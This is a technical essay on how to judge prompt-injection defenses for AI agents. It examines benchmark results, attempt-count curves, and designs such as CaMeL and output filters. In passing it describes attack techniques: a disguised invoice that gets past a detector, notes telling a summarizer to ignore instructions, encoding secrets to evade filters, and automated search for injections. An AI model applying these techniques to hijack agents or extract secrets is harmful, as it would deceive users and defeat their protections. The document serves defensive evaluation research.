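In one set of results from Nasr and colleagues, the attack only partly succeeds in the no-defense control. They ran their automated search on 80 AgentDojo scenarios, with up to 800 queries each. Spotlighting is the prompting defense that uses special delimiters.

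| Model | ASR with no defense | ASR with Spotlighting |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100% | 99% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 100% | 99% |
| MetaSecAlign 70B | 96% | 99% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 75% | 47% |

For the first three models, the search succeeds almost every time without a defense, and Spotlighting makes no difference. For GPT-5 Mini, the ASR is 28 percentage points lower with Spotlighting, but this drop is harder to interpret because the search had already failed in about 20 of the 80 scenarios without a defense.

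GPT-5 Mini may resist injection in those 20 scenarios, or the search may have missed injections that would have worked. There is good evidence that it misses some. Nasr and colleagues ran it only once per scenario, and they report high variance between runs. They also compared it with the human contestants on 29 scenarios. These covered several models, including GPT-5 Mini, and several defenses. The search succeeded in 69% of the scenarios, and at least one person succeeded in every one. Nasr and colleagues think that running more searches in parallel would give a high ASR against GPT-5 Mini too.

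With 80 scenarios, the 28-point gap is too large to dismiss as luck. Spotlighting probably made successful injections harder for this search to find, but that doesn't show it made them rarer or harder for a determined person to write. GPT-5 Mini may also follow the instruction about delimiters better than the other models, in which case the protection is real but depends on the model. The results in the table are consistent with either explanation. Nasr and colleagues' GPT-5 Mini results don't justify their conclusion that prompting defenses offer no improvement over the undefended model.

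The no-defense control succeeded in about 60 scenarios, and the search beat Spotlighting in about 38. The search's success rate against Spotlighting in the scenarios where the control worked could be anywhere from 30%, if as many of the 38 as possible are outside the 60, to 63%, if all 38 are among them. Results for each scenario would narrow this range, but it would be better to repeat the search with fresh starts until the undefended success rate is close to 100%, and then measure the defense with the same effort.

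The control also needs to cover the same scenarios as the test. On GPT-5 Mini, the search had an ASR of 81% against Protect AI's detector and 75% with no defense. The detector probably didn't help the attacker, since the 81% excludes injection tasks that the detector's deletions made impossible, while the 75% includes them.

### Agents that plan before they read

Some designs should produce a success rate of zero, and CaMeL is the best-known example. According to *CaMeLoT*, CaMeL builds on Simon Willison's 2023 suggestion to split the agent's work between two language models. The privileged model sees the user's request and plans the work, while the quarantined model reads untrusted text and has no tools.

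Suppose a user asks the agent to send a project report to the address in Bob's latest email. Before anyone has opened the email, the privileged model writes a short program in a restricted form of Python. The program fetches the email, extracts an address, fetches the report and sends it to that address. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, then runs the program line by line.

When the interpreter reaches the line that extracts the address, it passes the email to the quarantined model. It stores the returned value in a variable, with tags that record where the value came from and who may read it. An attacker who put text in the email could make the quarantined model return the attacker's address, but could not add a line to the program, because the privileged model never sees the email.

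The split between the two models therefore protects the plan, but the attacker can still redirect the report. To prevent this, the interpreter checks the tags against a security policy before it sends anything. If the policy lets the report go only to its permitted readers, and the attacker's address isn't one of them, the interpreter stops the call.

Nasr and colleagues left CaMeL, AgentDojo's tool filter and a similar design called IPIGuard out of their experiments because the agent plans before it reads the injected text, so the attack is "guaranteed to fail in most of the selected scenarios". They add that these designs are not a complete solution because they suit a limited set of tasks, and suggest testing them on scenarios where the data has some influence on what the agent does.

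*AutoDojo* did include CaMeL. ASR against CaMeL was between 0.0% and 1.8% across five models, and adaptive attacks did no better than the fixed message, to within about one case. That would be a warning sign on an image classifier, but it is expected from CaMeL's design because the search has almost nothing to adapt to. The 1.8% came from seven cases on GPT-5.4 mini, all in the travel suite, with the same number under both attacks. Some of them may be attacks that only aim to change what the agent tells its user, which doesn't require a forbidden tool call.

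The no-defense control supports the result for GPT-4o mini, because the fixed message succeeded in 58.6% of cases without CaMeL and in none with it. The user-request control is still missing. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes CaMeL's task performance as comparable to an undefended agent's, but *AutoDojo* found that GPT-4o mini completed 26.3% of user tasks with CaMeL and 66.7% without it. An agent that fails at many of its user's tasks may also be unable to do many of the attacker's.

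CaMeL's protection is easier to compare with provable image defenses than with defenses tested by attack. Carlini and colleagues prefer proofs where they are available. An image proof typically shows that no adversarial image exists within a distance ε of certain test images. It doesn't cover other images, and it can't hold for an unlimited ε, because the attacker could then substitute another picture. The argument for CaMeL, by contrast, covers any injected text of any length, for any request, but only for the actions that the policies govern, and only if the policies and the interpreter are correct.

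Neither condition is easy to meet. *AutoDojo* didn't run CaMeL on AgentDyn because that would have required writing extensive policies for each suite. According to *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025), Python features such as variables whose types can change and errors that redirect the program make code hard to analyze before it runs and rule out strong guarantees about where information flows. An evaluator can learn more by looking for faults in the policies or the language than by rewording the injection.

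### When the data decides the action

Planning first works when the user has said what to do, but many people use agents to avoid having to do that. Debenedetti and colleagues wanted to extend AgentDojo with tasks that isolation can't directly solve, and *AutoDojo* sorts user tasks by how much they leave to outside text. A fully specified request names the action and all its details, such as changing an address to one the user types. A parameter-open request names the action but leaves details to a document, such as paying the bill in a certain file. An action-open request leaves the action itself to the document, as in "Please do all the tasks I have on my TODO list".

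The attacker in this benchmark can't see the model, the defense or the user's request. They start with several existing injections and learn only how many user tasks that read the document ended with the agent doing what the attacker wanted. An optimizer, Gemini 3.1 Pro, uses the five best attempts so far to guess what kind of defense is active and write a new injection. It gets six rounds for each target.

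The fixed message never succeeded against PIGuard on GPT-4o mini, but these injections succeeded in 28.0% of cases overall: 17.3% of fully specified cases, 31.1% of parameter-open cases and 54.2% of action-open cases. The action-open figure is less reliable than the others because it comes from 13 successes in 24 cases, built from only four user tasks. Two of the three AgentDyn suites showed the same pattern with more tasks. In the third, which covers everyday errands, all three kinds of task were about equally vulnerable.

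In one parameter-open case, the user asks the agent to pay December's bill, and the attacker has placed text in the bill. The fixed message addresses the AI assistant directly and tells it to make a payment before doing anything else. PIGuard removes nearly all of it, leaving a harmless fragment. The optimized version is a plausible invoice with a verification fee of 0.01, a payee account and a notice that the payment destination has changed. None of its sentences reads like an instruction to the agent, so PIGuard passes it on unchanged and the agent pays the attacker.

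The unlimited attack comes closest to its image counterpart when a user asks an agent to do everything on a list, because the user has given the list their own authority. If an attacker can rewrite the whole list, a useful agent will follow it without having misread anything, just as a classifier is right to answer "dog" when an attacker has replaced the image with a picture of a dog. An evaluator could include this case as a test in which the attack should succeed. An agent that does nothing when the attacker wrote the entire list probably can't follow a list from the user either.

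Some defenses would fail that test by design. Progent checks tool calls against a list of permissions, and DRIFT makes the agent follow a planned sequence of steps. For many action-open tasks, both allow only tools that read data. This prevents the attacker from making the agent change anything, but it also prevents the agent from paying the rent when that is on the user's list. On GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, both defenses kept the ASR on action-open tasks below 10%. On DeepSeek-v4-Flash, adaptive injections got past Progent in 5 of the 24 action-open cases, so the protection depends partly on the models involved. A low ASR on these tasks usually reflects a decision about how much to let the user delegate, and doesn't show that the agent can tell the user's list entries from the attacker's.

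### Zero leaks from an output filter

Zeros also appear in evaluations of much simpler defenses. In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*, Deep, Emmons and colleagues (2026) put three secrets, including an authentication token, into a chatbot's hidden instructions and tried to extract them. Their attacker types directly into the chat, so this isn't prompt injection as defined here, but the problem of interpreting a zero is the same. The attacker, a language model, sent ten messages per round, rewrote the ones that came closest and tried new strategies from a collection of more than 40.

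Deep and colleagues tested an undefended chatbot and eight defended versions. The defenses included security rules in the instructions, delimiters around the user's message, screening of incoming messages, and an output filter, a few lines of ordinary code that block any reply containing a piece of the hidden instructions. Each of the five other single defenses failed within 277 rounds. With the output filter, either alone or combined with all the other defenses, the chatbot never leaked in 500 rounds in any of three runs. Deep and colleagues report 15,000 attacks without a leak. Three runs of 5,000 attacks for each of the two configurations make 30,000, so the figure may refer to each configuration separately.

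Deep and colleagues conclude that application code has to enforce security because the model can't. Most of them work for Swept AI, which sells the kind of testing that the paper recommends, but their argument is sensible and resembles the one for CaMeL. Persuading the model doesn't help an attacker if a separate program checks the result, because a check such as a string comparison gives the same answer whatever the conversation was about.

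They measured leaks with a program that, like the filter, searches the reply for the secrets and for pieces of the hidden instructions. The filter therefore removes the replies that the scorer would count, so the scorer will report almost no leaks however good the attack is. If the attacker had persuaded the chatbot to spell out the token letter by letter or encode it in base64, the filter would have let the reply through and the scorer would have recorded a zero. Deep and colleagues acknowledge that both programs miss encoded and reworded secrets. They leave this for future work, but it means we can't tell from their main result whether the defense is sound or the scorer missed successful attacks.

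The no-defense control doesn't expose the problem, because the undefended chatbot revealed everything almost immediately, which shows that the attack works on the model. The control for the combined defenses is less reassuring. When Deep and colleagues removed only the output filter, 23 of 5,000 attacks leaked something, and the worst scored 0.10. A complete secret is worth 0.30, so none of those attacks obtained one. The combined version would probably have scored zero for secrets even without the filter.

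A sound defense and a badly run attack can produce the same attack success rate, so the evaluator needs other evidence to distinguish them. The defender should be able to state in advance which step of the attack the software makes impossible, and removing only the protection against that step should let the attack succeed again. The evaluator should also measure harm independently of the defense's own definition of it. CaMeL can meet these conditions for an unauthorized email, because the scoring program checks the simulated mailbox, not the policy's decision.

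The output filter meets the first two for secrets copied word for word, but nobody has yet applied the third to it. An evaluator could do so with little effort by asking the chatbot for the token with a space between each character and having the scorer remove the spaces before it searches for the token.

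## Should success rise with the attacker's budget?

For image attacks, Carlini and colleagues treat any drop in success at a larger perturbation budget as a sign that the attack is flawed. To run the same check on prompt injection, an evaluator needs a different measure of the attacker's budget.

Budget here means how many injections the attacker may deliver to the live target, how long they may be, and in how many places they may appear. It doesn't include the effort of finding an injection beforehand. An attacker could test injections for weeks on a copy of the agent and then send a single email.

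The argument behind the check is short. Let A(b) be the set of attacks that the rules permit under budget b, and let s(a) be the probability that attack a succeeds in a given scenario. The best an attacker can achieve is

S(b) = max { s(a) : a ∈ A(b) }

If every attack in A(b) also belongs to A(b′), then S(b) ≤ S(b′), because the best attack under b is still available under b′. The same holds for the average over many scenarios if the evaluator uses the same scenarios for both budgets.

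This inequality allows a flat curve. Under the 2019 checklist, success should "strictly" increase, which is reasonable for images because the curve has to reach 100% eventually. Prompt injection has no such guaranteed endpoint, so S(b) can stay at zero or level off at any value, and only a decrease counts against the evaluation.

### Which budgets put attackers in order

An attacker allowed ten attempts can stop after one, so a larger budget permits every attack that a smaller one does. The best achievable success rate therefore can't fall as the budget grows, provided the evaluator counts a scenario as broken once any attempt succeeds. If the evaluator instead reports the average success rate per attempt, that number can fall, for example because the attacker tried their best idea first.

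Anthropic reported some tests of browser agents as an average of this kind. Its adaptive attacker had 100 attempts in each environment, and the published rate is the percentage of all attacks that succeeded. For Claude Opus 4.5, the rate was 8.0% for the model alone and 1.4% with improved safeguards. If every environment received the full 100 attempts, 1.4% could mean that the attacker found one or two working injections in each environment, or that its injections succeeded constantly in a few environments and never in the others.

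Counting success within k attempts avoids this ambiguity but makes the check nearly uninformative. Evaluators can record one series of attempts per scenario and count how many scenarios the attacker had broken after 1, 10 and 100 attempts. This count can't fall, even if the test was flawed, because a broken scenario stays broken. The check is informative on images because evaluators typically run a new search at each ε, and a search with a larger budget may do worse. Success could also fall between separate batches of 10 and 100 attempts, but mostly because of chance or a software fault. Success is still worth plotting against the number of attempts because the shape of the curve is informative.

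If the attacker's budget is a maximum injection length, raising it should never lower the best attack's success rate, because a 20-token injection also satisfies a limit of 100 tokens. This doesn't hold if the budget sets an exact length. Suppose a blunt 20-token order succeeds in 60% of scenarios, while the best injections of exactly 100 tokens succeed in 40% because a detector catches more of them. Both results can be correct. But an attacker allowed up to 100 tokens could still send the 20-token order, so a reported 40% for "at most 100" would mean that the search had missed it. With an "at most n tokens" rule, the check works as it does on images, if the evaluator runs a new search at each limit.

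The **number of places** the attacker controls is harder to use as a budget. An additional place never lowers the best achievable success, because the attacker can leave it alone. But the number alone doesn't rank attackers, since control of two obscure web pages may help less than control of the one email that the agent is sure to read. The evaluator has to add places one by one from a fixed list, or let the attacker choose any m places from it. An attack that fills every available place breaks the nesting again, because a detector may notice the same instruction more easily when it appears in five documents.

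*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a large public contest that allowed one fixed insertion point per scenario, so its results can't show what a second insertion point would add.

### Success within k attempts

Suppose each attempt on a scenario succeeds with probability p, independently of the others. One attempt fails with probability 1 − p, and k attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)ᵏ. The probability that at least one succeeds is

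1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If each injection attempt independently has a 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 9.6% for 10 attempts and 63.4% for 100. A defense that stops 99 of every 100 injections will therefore probably fail at least once against an attacker who can send 100 emails.

Scenarios also differ in difficulty. Suppose half of them have p = 2% and nobody can break the rest. The average success rate for one attempt is still 1%, and after 10 attempts it is 9.1%, almost the same as if every scenario had p = 1%. After 100 attempts it is 43.4%, which is 20 points lower than in that case, and it can never pass 50%. The early part of the curve is therefore a poor guide to where it will end.

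If attempts are independent repeats and the per-attempt success probability p differs between scenarios, the measured curve can lie above 1 − (1 − p)^k, computed with the average p, only by chance. Doubling p less than doubles the probability of success within several attempts, so scenarios with above-average p raise the measured success rate by less than scenarios with below-average p lower it.

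If success within k attempts is well above the formula's value, the attempts weren't independent repeats. The attacker may have learned from earlier failures or worked through a list of different attacks. For example, if exactly one attack on a list of 100 works in each scenario, a randomly chosen one succeeds 1% of the time, but an attacker who tries the whole list breaks every scenario.

### What testers found

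In January 2025 the US AI Safety Institute, now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), published a small experiment on repeated attack attempts in *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*. The agent ran on the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet in AgentDojo. The five injection tasks ranged from sending a harmless email to a stranger to emailing out the user's five largest files, deleting them and demanding a ransom.

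A single attempt at each attack succeeded 57% of the time on average, and at least one of 25 attempts succeeded 80% of the time. If every scenario had the same 57% chance of success, 25 independent attempts would all fail less than once in a billion times. All 25 failed in about a fifth of cases, so the chance of success must have differed greatly between scenarios.

CAISI repeated the same attacks, so the attempts differed only because of randomness in the model's output. If the model resists one attack text 25 times, that is weak evidence that it would resist others. In a separate test, CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute wrote new attacks for this model and tried them on user tasks they had held back during development. In AgentDojo's office suite, the strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time, and the strongest new one succeeded 81% of the time.

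Public contests collect many different attack texts. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes one in which nearly 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts on agents built on 22 models. Attacks succeeded 5.7% of the time when participants typed them directly as the user and 27.1% of the time when they placed them in third-party data.

Zou and colleagues then selected 4,700 successful attacks on 44 behaviors, such as making a forbidden purchase, and replayed them against 19 models. Agents broke their rules on 20% to 60% of the behaviors with one query, and the share rose to close to 100% for most models with ten. This is about as fast as the formula allows, since a 20% success rate per attempt would give 89% after ten.

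The steep rise in success depends on how the attacks were chosen. Each had already beaten some model, and the query count leaves out the month that nearly 2,000 people spent searching for them. The list also has only about 107 attacks per behavior, so 100 queries nearly use it up.

The contest that Dziemian and colleagues analyze involved only prompt injection. Its 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. In most scenarios, an injection had to trigger a harmful action and keep any sign of it out of the agent's final reply. The success rate per attempt ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants eventually succeeded against Gemini in all 37 scored scenarios and against Opus 4.5 in 13.

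Dziemian and colleagues plot the number of successful attacks against the number of attempts and get a nearly straight line for every model. They take this to confirm that even the more robust models remain susceptible under sustained pressure. But the plot also counts repeated successes in scenarios that someone has already broken, so the line could keep rising even if most scenarios never broke.

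Opus 4.5 faced about 12,000 attempts, or roughly 320 per scenario. If each attempt had a 0.5% chance of success in every scenario, participants would have broken about 30 of the 37 scenarios, but they broke only 13. The model's weaknesses were probably concentrated in a few scenarios, although participants may also have spent more time where they were already winning.

CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* also emphasizes that participants found at least one successful attack against every model. This is easy to achieve with so many attempts. A model that fails once in 4,000 attempts on average would have a 95% chance of failing at least once in 12,000 attempts.

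The attempts in this contest weren't independent either. For several models, the line became steeper between 4,000 and 9,000 attempts, and Dziemian and colleagues suggest that participants had found strong strategies and reused them. Variants of one template, which told the agent that it was in a simulation with a control panel, worked in 21 scenarios and against nine models.

### Attempt counts in system cards

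Developers report test results for a new model in a document called a system card. Anthropic's system cards give the success rate of prompt injections by number of attempts for several models, and most of the available figures come from press reports about the cards.

Narisetty and colleagues cite attack success rates against Opus 4.5 of 4.7% for one attempt and 63% for a hundred. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* adds a rate of 33.6% for ten attempts. The tests used a benchmark from Gray Swan, the security firm that hosted both contests. Anthropic's card lists the benchmark under tool use, with coding tested separately.

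VentureBeat reported February 2026 attack success rates for Claude Opus 4.6 that differed greatly between tasks. When the agent operated a graphical interface with extended thinking (reasoning at length before acting), a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and at least one of 200 attempts succeeded 78.6% of the time. Safeguards lowered the rate for 200 attempts to 57.1%. In a constrained coding environment, all 200 attempts failed even without safeguards.

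The July 2026 card for Claude Opus 5 uses a newer benchmark. According to TechFeed, Anthropic developed it with Gray Swan, the UK AI Security Institute and CAISI, and it has 1,130 attacks on 28 scenarios. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes attack success rates for Opus 5 of 0.2% for one attempt and 2.0% within 15 attempts, compared with 0.5% and 5.5% for Opus 4.8. The best model from another company was Meta's Muse Spark, at 16.5% within 15 attempts. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was at 20.0%.

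The last column below applies the formula to each one-attempt rate, as if all scenarios were equally hard.

| Agent | Reported by | One attempt | Attempts allowed | Measured success | Formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, five injection tasks | CAISI | 57% | 25 | 80% | ~100% |
| Opus 4.5, tool use | The Decoder | 4.7% | 10 | 33.6% | 38.2% |
| Opus 4.5, tool use | The Decoder | 4.7% | 100 | 63% | 99.2% |
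| Opus 4.6, graphical interface | VentureBeat | 17.8% | 200 | 78.6% | ~100% |
| Opus 4.8, newer benchmark | Schneier on Security | 0.5% | 15 | 5.5% | 7.2% |
| Opus 5, newer benchmark | Schneier on Security | 0.2% | 15 | 2.0% | 3.0% |

Every measured curve lies below the formula's curve, as expected when scenarios differ in difficulty. The gap is small after 10 or 15 attempts and large after 100 or more.

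The Opus 5 result could come from a single weak scenario. If one scenario in 28 gave the attacker a 5.6% chance per attempt and the others gave none, the average success rate would be 0.2% after one attempt and 2.1% after fifteen, and it would level off at 3.6%. If several other scenarios had very small chances, the curve would keep climbing. Fifteen attempts are too few to distinguish these cases.

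OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5 doesn't show how attack success changes with the number of attempts. VentureBeat reports that the card's only prompt injection figure is a robustness score of 0.963, down from 0.998 for GPT-5.4-thinking. If the score is one minus the attack success rate, 3.7% of attempts succeed. If repeated attempts on a scenario are also independent, the average chance of at least one success in 15 attempts could be anywhere from 3.7%, if the same few scenarios always break and the rest never do, to 43%, if all scenarios are equally vulnerable.

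More attempts from a fixed list also can't replace a better attacker. Anthropic tested browser agents against an attacker that adapts to the model's behavior. Without safeguards and with extended thinking, the attacks succeeded 29.7% of the time against Claude Mythos 5 and 0.93% of the time against Claude Sonnet 5. The order is reversed on the newer benchmark, where the success rate within 15 attempts was 2.6% against Mythos 5 and 5.9% against Sonnet 5. The two tests use different tasks and different attackers, so the reason for the reversal isn't clear, but an attempt curve evidently can't rank models for all purposes.

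The adaptive browser attack succeeded 3.70% of the time against Opus 5 without safeguards. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports no successful attacks across 129 browser scenarios, presumably with safeguards on.

### When the curve levels off

If the attack success rate levels off below 100% as attempts increase, more attempts of the same kind are no longer helping. In some of the remaining scenarios, the attack may be impossible, perhaps because the agent lacks the tool the attacker needs. Others may be vulnerable to attacks the tester didn't try, or may break so rarely that the test ended before any attack succeeded.

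It is hard to tell from the Opus 4.5 figures whether some scenarios never break or just break very rarely. Two hypothetical sets of scenarios fit the figures about equally well. In one, 63% of scenarios break with probability 7.5% per attempt, and the other 37% never break. In the other, 60% break with probability 7.7% per attempt, and the remaining 40% break once in 1,250 attempts on average.

| Attempts | Reported | 37% never break | All can break |
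|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 33.6% | 34.1% | 33.4% |
| 100 | 63% | 63.0% | 63.1% |
| 1,000 | not reported | 63.0% | 82.0% |

After 10,000 attempts, the attacker would have broken almost everything in the second set. Whether a defender should worry depends on how many attempts a real attacker can make before someone notices.

A curve that stays at zero also doesn't show that an attacker with a larger budget would fail. If an attack fails 200 times in a row on one scenario, the usual 95% upper confidence limit still allows a success probability of about 1.5% per attempt. At that rate, an attacker with 1,000 attempts would almost certainly succeed at least once. The 200 failed coding attacks on Opus 4.6 are encouraging, but they don't rule this out.

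A defense that halves a small per-attempt success probability p makes the attacker send about twice as many injections to reach the same success rate, but success still levels off at the same ceiling. A defense that makes some scenarios unbreakable lowers that ceiling. The safeguards on Opus 4.6 cut success within 200 attempts from 78.6% to 57.1%, which could come from either effect or both.

Evaluators can learn more by concentrating on the scenarios where every attack failed. They can run the user-request control to find tasks that the agent can't do at all, then write new attacks for the remaining scenarios and make many more attempts. If the defender has named the scenarios that the software blocks, evaluators can also check whether they are the same ones.

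A flat curve can also mean that the attacks are out of date. *Prompt Injection Robustness*, a set of notes on the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, gives a success rate of 0.1% for one attempt on the benchmark built from the 2025 contest, and still near zero for 100 attempts. TechFeed reports that Anthropic replaced that benchmark because its models had nearly saturated it. The new list of attacks produced rates above zero again. Dziemian and colleagues also share successful attacks with the companies whose models they broke. Those companies could train on the attacks, so a low curve on known attacks may partly reflect that training.

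### Injection length as a measure of distance

An evaluator can plot attack success at every budget by running one unbounded attack that finds the smallest successful distortion for each image. As Carlini and colleagues point out, the evaluator then only has to sort the images by distortion size and count how many fall below each threshold.

The closest equivalent for prompt injection comes from a contest that Nasr and colleagues ran, which gave prizes for the shortest injections and scored each success as 5,000 points minus the number of tokens used. An evaluator could take the shortest successful injection for each challenge and plot the share of challenges broken within n tokens. Each of these lengths is only an upper limit on the minimum needed, because a shorter injection that nobody found may exist.

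The organizers penalized tokens to encourage participants to keep improving their injections, and they describe the 5,000 figure as arbitrary. The penalty was mild, since a 400-token success still earned 4,600 points.

Their automated search could supply similar data. It sorts candidates into a grid by length and diversity and keeps the best one in each cell. Each cell covers a range of lengths, so success can fall from one range to the next even when the evaluation is sound, as it can under "exactly n tokens". An evaluator could get an "at most n" curve by taking the best result over all ranges up to n.

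Image researchers can assume that a change within ε keeps the true label, but prompt injection researchers can't assume that text with fewer tokens is closer to harmless. Changing one digit in an account number changes who gets paid, while adding three paragraphs of delivery terms may change nothing.

Token count is also a poor substitute for ε because it measures only the length of the injection, whereas ε limits the difference between the attacked image and the original. A thirty-token injection would make up most of a calendar entry but almost none of a long report.

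Extra words can make an injection less conspicuous, as with the fake invoice that got past PIGuard. One text that got past Protect AI's detector cited a company policy requiring every rescheduled meeting to be logged by deleting a temporary file.

Extra length can also help an attacker get around a specific defense. Attackers who knew about MELON's second run, in which the agent only summarizes, added a note telling any system that was summarizing the file to ignore the instructions. Knowing about the second run raised the search's success rate against MELON on Llama 3.3 70B from 76% to 95%.

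Carlini and colleagues mention malware as a case where the size of the change may not matter, as long as the program still does its damage. Prompt injection is similar because the attacker needs text that makes the agent act, and the length of that text matters mainly for convenience.

Length is still a sensible budget where the attacker faces a real character limit, as in a calendar title or a review form. The evaluator can then state "at most n tokens" in the threat model and run a separate search at each of several limits, such as 50, 100 and 200 tokens. If the measured success rate is lower at 200 than at 100 by more than chance would explain, the search at 200 missed injections that the search at 100 found.

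## Should iterative search beat one-shot and random attacks?

Three of the image checks concern search effort, meaning the queries, steps and restarts an attacker uses to find an injection before trying it on the live target. Iterative attacks should beat single-step ones, random sampling shouldn't find adversarial images that the optimizer missed, and doubling the number of iterations should change almost nothing.

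Carlini and colleagues argue that the threat model should not limit search effort. They see few realistic situations in which an attacker could compute 100 steps of gradient descent but not 1,000, so they ask evaluators to keep searching until the result stops changing. Nasr and colleagues take the same view of attacks on text, writing that a defense offers no real computational security if a cluster of GPUs can defeat it within a day.

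Each check has a counterpart for prompt injection. The single-step attack becomes a fixed template that the attacker sends without testing it first. Random sampling becomes random rewording of an injection. Doubling the iterations, which checks for convergence, becomes doubling the queries or restarting the search. Evaluators can run all of these checks, but the results are harder to interpret than for images, and the convergence check is the least reliable.

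### How the searches work

Nasr and colleagues divide their attack loop into four steps: propose, score, select and update. In the update step, the attacker changes whatever produces the next batch of candidates.

The evolutionary search on AgentDojo uses a language model called the mutator, Gemini 2.5 Pro, to write eight candidate attacks per round. The mutator's prompt contains the attacker's goal, the tool calls the agent has to make, and a sample of earlier attempts with their results. The sample includes some random attempts as well as the best ones, which keeps the search from narrowing too soon to variants of one idea.

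Scoring is the hard part of iterative search, because if the score only records whether the attack worked, every failure gets the same score and the search becomes random guessing. Suppose an agent reads an injection asking for an email, tells its user about the request, and doesn't send anything. That is closer to success than ignoring the text, but a yes-or-no score would be the same for both. Nasr and colleagues therefore have another model read the agent's output and rate the attempt from 1 to 10. The mutator sees both the rating and the output.

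The reinforcement learning version of Nasr and colleagues' attack trains the attacking model. In each session, the model tries five injections, seeing the response and a score after each one, and the best score counts as the session's result. After 32 sessions on the same example, a training algorithm adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. Nasr and colleagues used this version mainly on defenses with their own test sets, such as StruQ and Data Sentinel.

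*GPT-Red* (2026) describes another attacker trained by reinforcement learning, this time through self-play, in settings that include web browsing. When it attacks with images, it can revise its image many times, but only the final version is scored. This rule separates search effort from attempts against the target. Training also spreads the effort over many scenarios, so counting only the queries such an attacker makes in one scenario understates the total effort behind the attack.

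### Fixed templates against search

Nasr and colleagues also ran AgentDojo's fixed message on the 80 scenarios they used for the evolutionary search. The last column gives the median number of queries before the search first succeeded.

| Defense | Model | Fixed message | Search | Median queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | 100% | 13 |
| None | Llama 3.3 70B | 35% | 100% | 14 |
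| None | MetaSecAlign 70B | 5% | 96% | 37 |
| None | GPT-5 Mini | 0% | 75% | 58 |
| PIGuard | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0% | 71% | 46 |
| PIGuard | GPT-5 Mini | 0% | 49% | 82 |
| MELON | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0% | 89% | 20 |
| MELON | GPT-5 Mini | 0% | 71% | 110 |

The search passed the check by beating the fixed message in all 32 combinations of model and defense tested. Its lowest success rate, 47%, was above the fixed message's highest, 35%. The fixed message never worked against GPT-5 Mini, with or without a defense, so it could not have shown whether any defense helped that model.

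Part of the gap probably comes from the search having more tries rather than better injections. A scenario counts as broken by the search if any of up to 800 queries succeeds, while the fixed message is a single text. CAISI's experiment showed that resending the same text can also raise the success rate, so a fairer baseline would send the fixed message as many times as the search sends its candidates.

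The search also needed little iteration on undefended Gemini 2.5 Pro, where it took a median of 13 queries to succeed. With eight candidates per round, that puts the typical first success in the second round. Most of the improvement may therefore have come from trying about a dozen texts written for the task, with little from learning what failed. An evaluator could test this by running the mutator without feedback for the same number of queries.

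*AgentXploit* (2026) includes a partial version of that test, using a different attack loop on AgentDojo. One variant kept the record of earlier injections and whether they worked, but hid the agent's responses and the log of its actions. Another replaced the hand-picked starting texts with a collection from four existing sources. Changing the starting texts lowered attack success to 49.6%, a larger drop than hiding the responses and log caused. So much of an iterative attack's strength can come from its starting texts.

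The medians can also be misleading, because Nasr and colleagues left out the scenarios that the search never broke. With Spotlighting, the median for GPT-5 Mini was 73.5 queries, but the search broke only 47% of the scenarios. Counting each failure as more than 800 queries would raise the median to more than 800.

*AutoDojo* compares its own attack with four earlier adaptive attacks, allowing each the same number of runs against the target. Without a defense, its attack succeeded in 52.4% of cases and the best earlier one in 23.1%. With PIGuard the figures were 28.0% and 18.1%, and with Progent 7.7% and 5.1%. *AutoDojo*'s search had an advantage because two of the earlier attacks supplied some of its starting texts. Even so, another attack did better against one defense, DRIFT.

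These numbers may include a failed check. The 28.0% against PIGuard matches *AutoDojo*'s result for GPT-4o mini, so the comparison probably used that model. But against undefended GPT-4o mini, the fixed message alone succeeded in 58.6% of cases, compared with 52.4% for the optimized attack. If both figures cover the same cases, the search missed injections that were available from the start. Including the fixed message among the candidates and keeping whichever works better in each case would fix this.

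The attack in *Learning to Inject* (2026) avoids most of this problem by design. It uses 260 queries for each pair of tasks to learn a suffix, which it adds to one of AgentDojo's fixed templates. An empty or useless suffix leaves roughly the original template, so the best attack of this kind can hardly do worse than the template alone. However, it can't find an injection that starts in a completely different way.

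### Random rewording

For images, random sampling means drawing points uniformly from everything within ε of the original. Text has no such natural distribution. Random strings of tokens are gibberish, so an evaluator has to choose how to vary an injection while keeping it readable, and the strength of the check depends on that choice.

The best-known method comes from work on jailbreaks. In *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024) randomly scrambled letters, changed capitalization and altered characters in a harmful request. They repeated this until the model gave a harmful answer or they had used N attempts. Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 0.6% of 159 harmful requests when they were unaltered, 41% within 100 random variants and 78% within 10,000.

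Hughes and colleagues also ran the baseline missing from the fixed-message comparison, sending the plain request 500 times with ordinary randomness in the model's output. The reworded requests succeeded 3.5 to 22 times as often, depending on the model, so the changes to the text accounted for most of their success.

*Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025, Google DeepMind) tried the same idea on prompt injection. A fixed injection telling an undefended Gemini 2.0 to email the user's passport number to the attacker worked on 4% of 500 held-out conversations. The researchers then randomly removed vowels and changed the case of letters 100 times, and kept the version that did best on a separate training set, which worked on 32% of the held-out conversations. Shuffling the word order made the attack much less effective, because the model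 no longer understood the instruction.

Their three optimizing attacks all did better than random rewording on the same kind of task, as they should, with success rates from 53% to nearly 100%, depending on the attack and the email format. But the image check also tests whether random sampling breaks any single case that the optimizer missed, and a comparison of averages can't show this.

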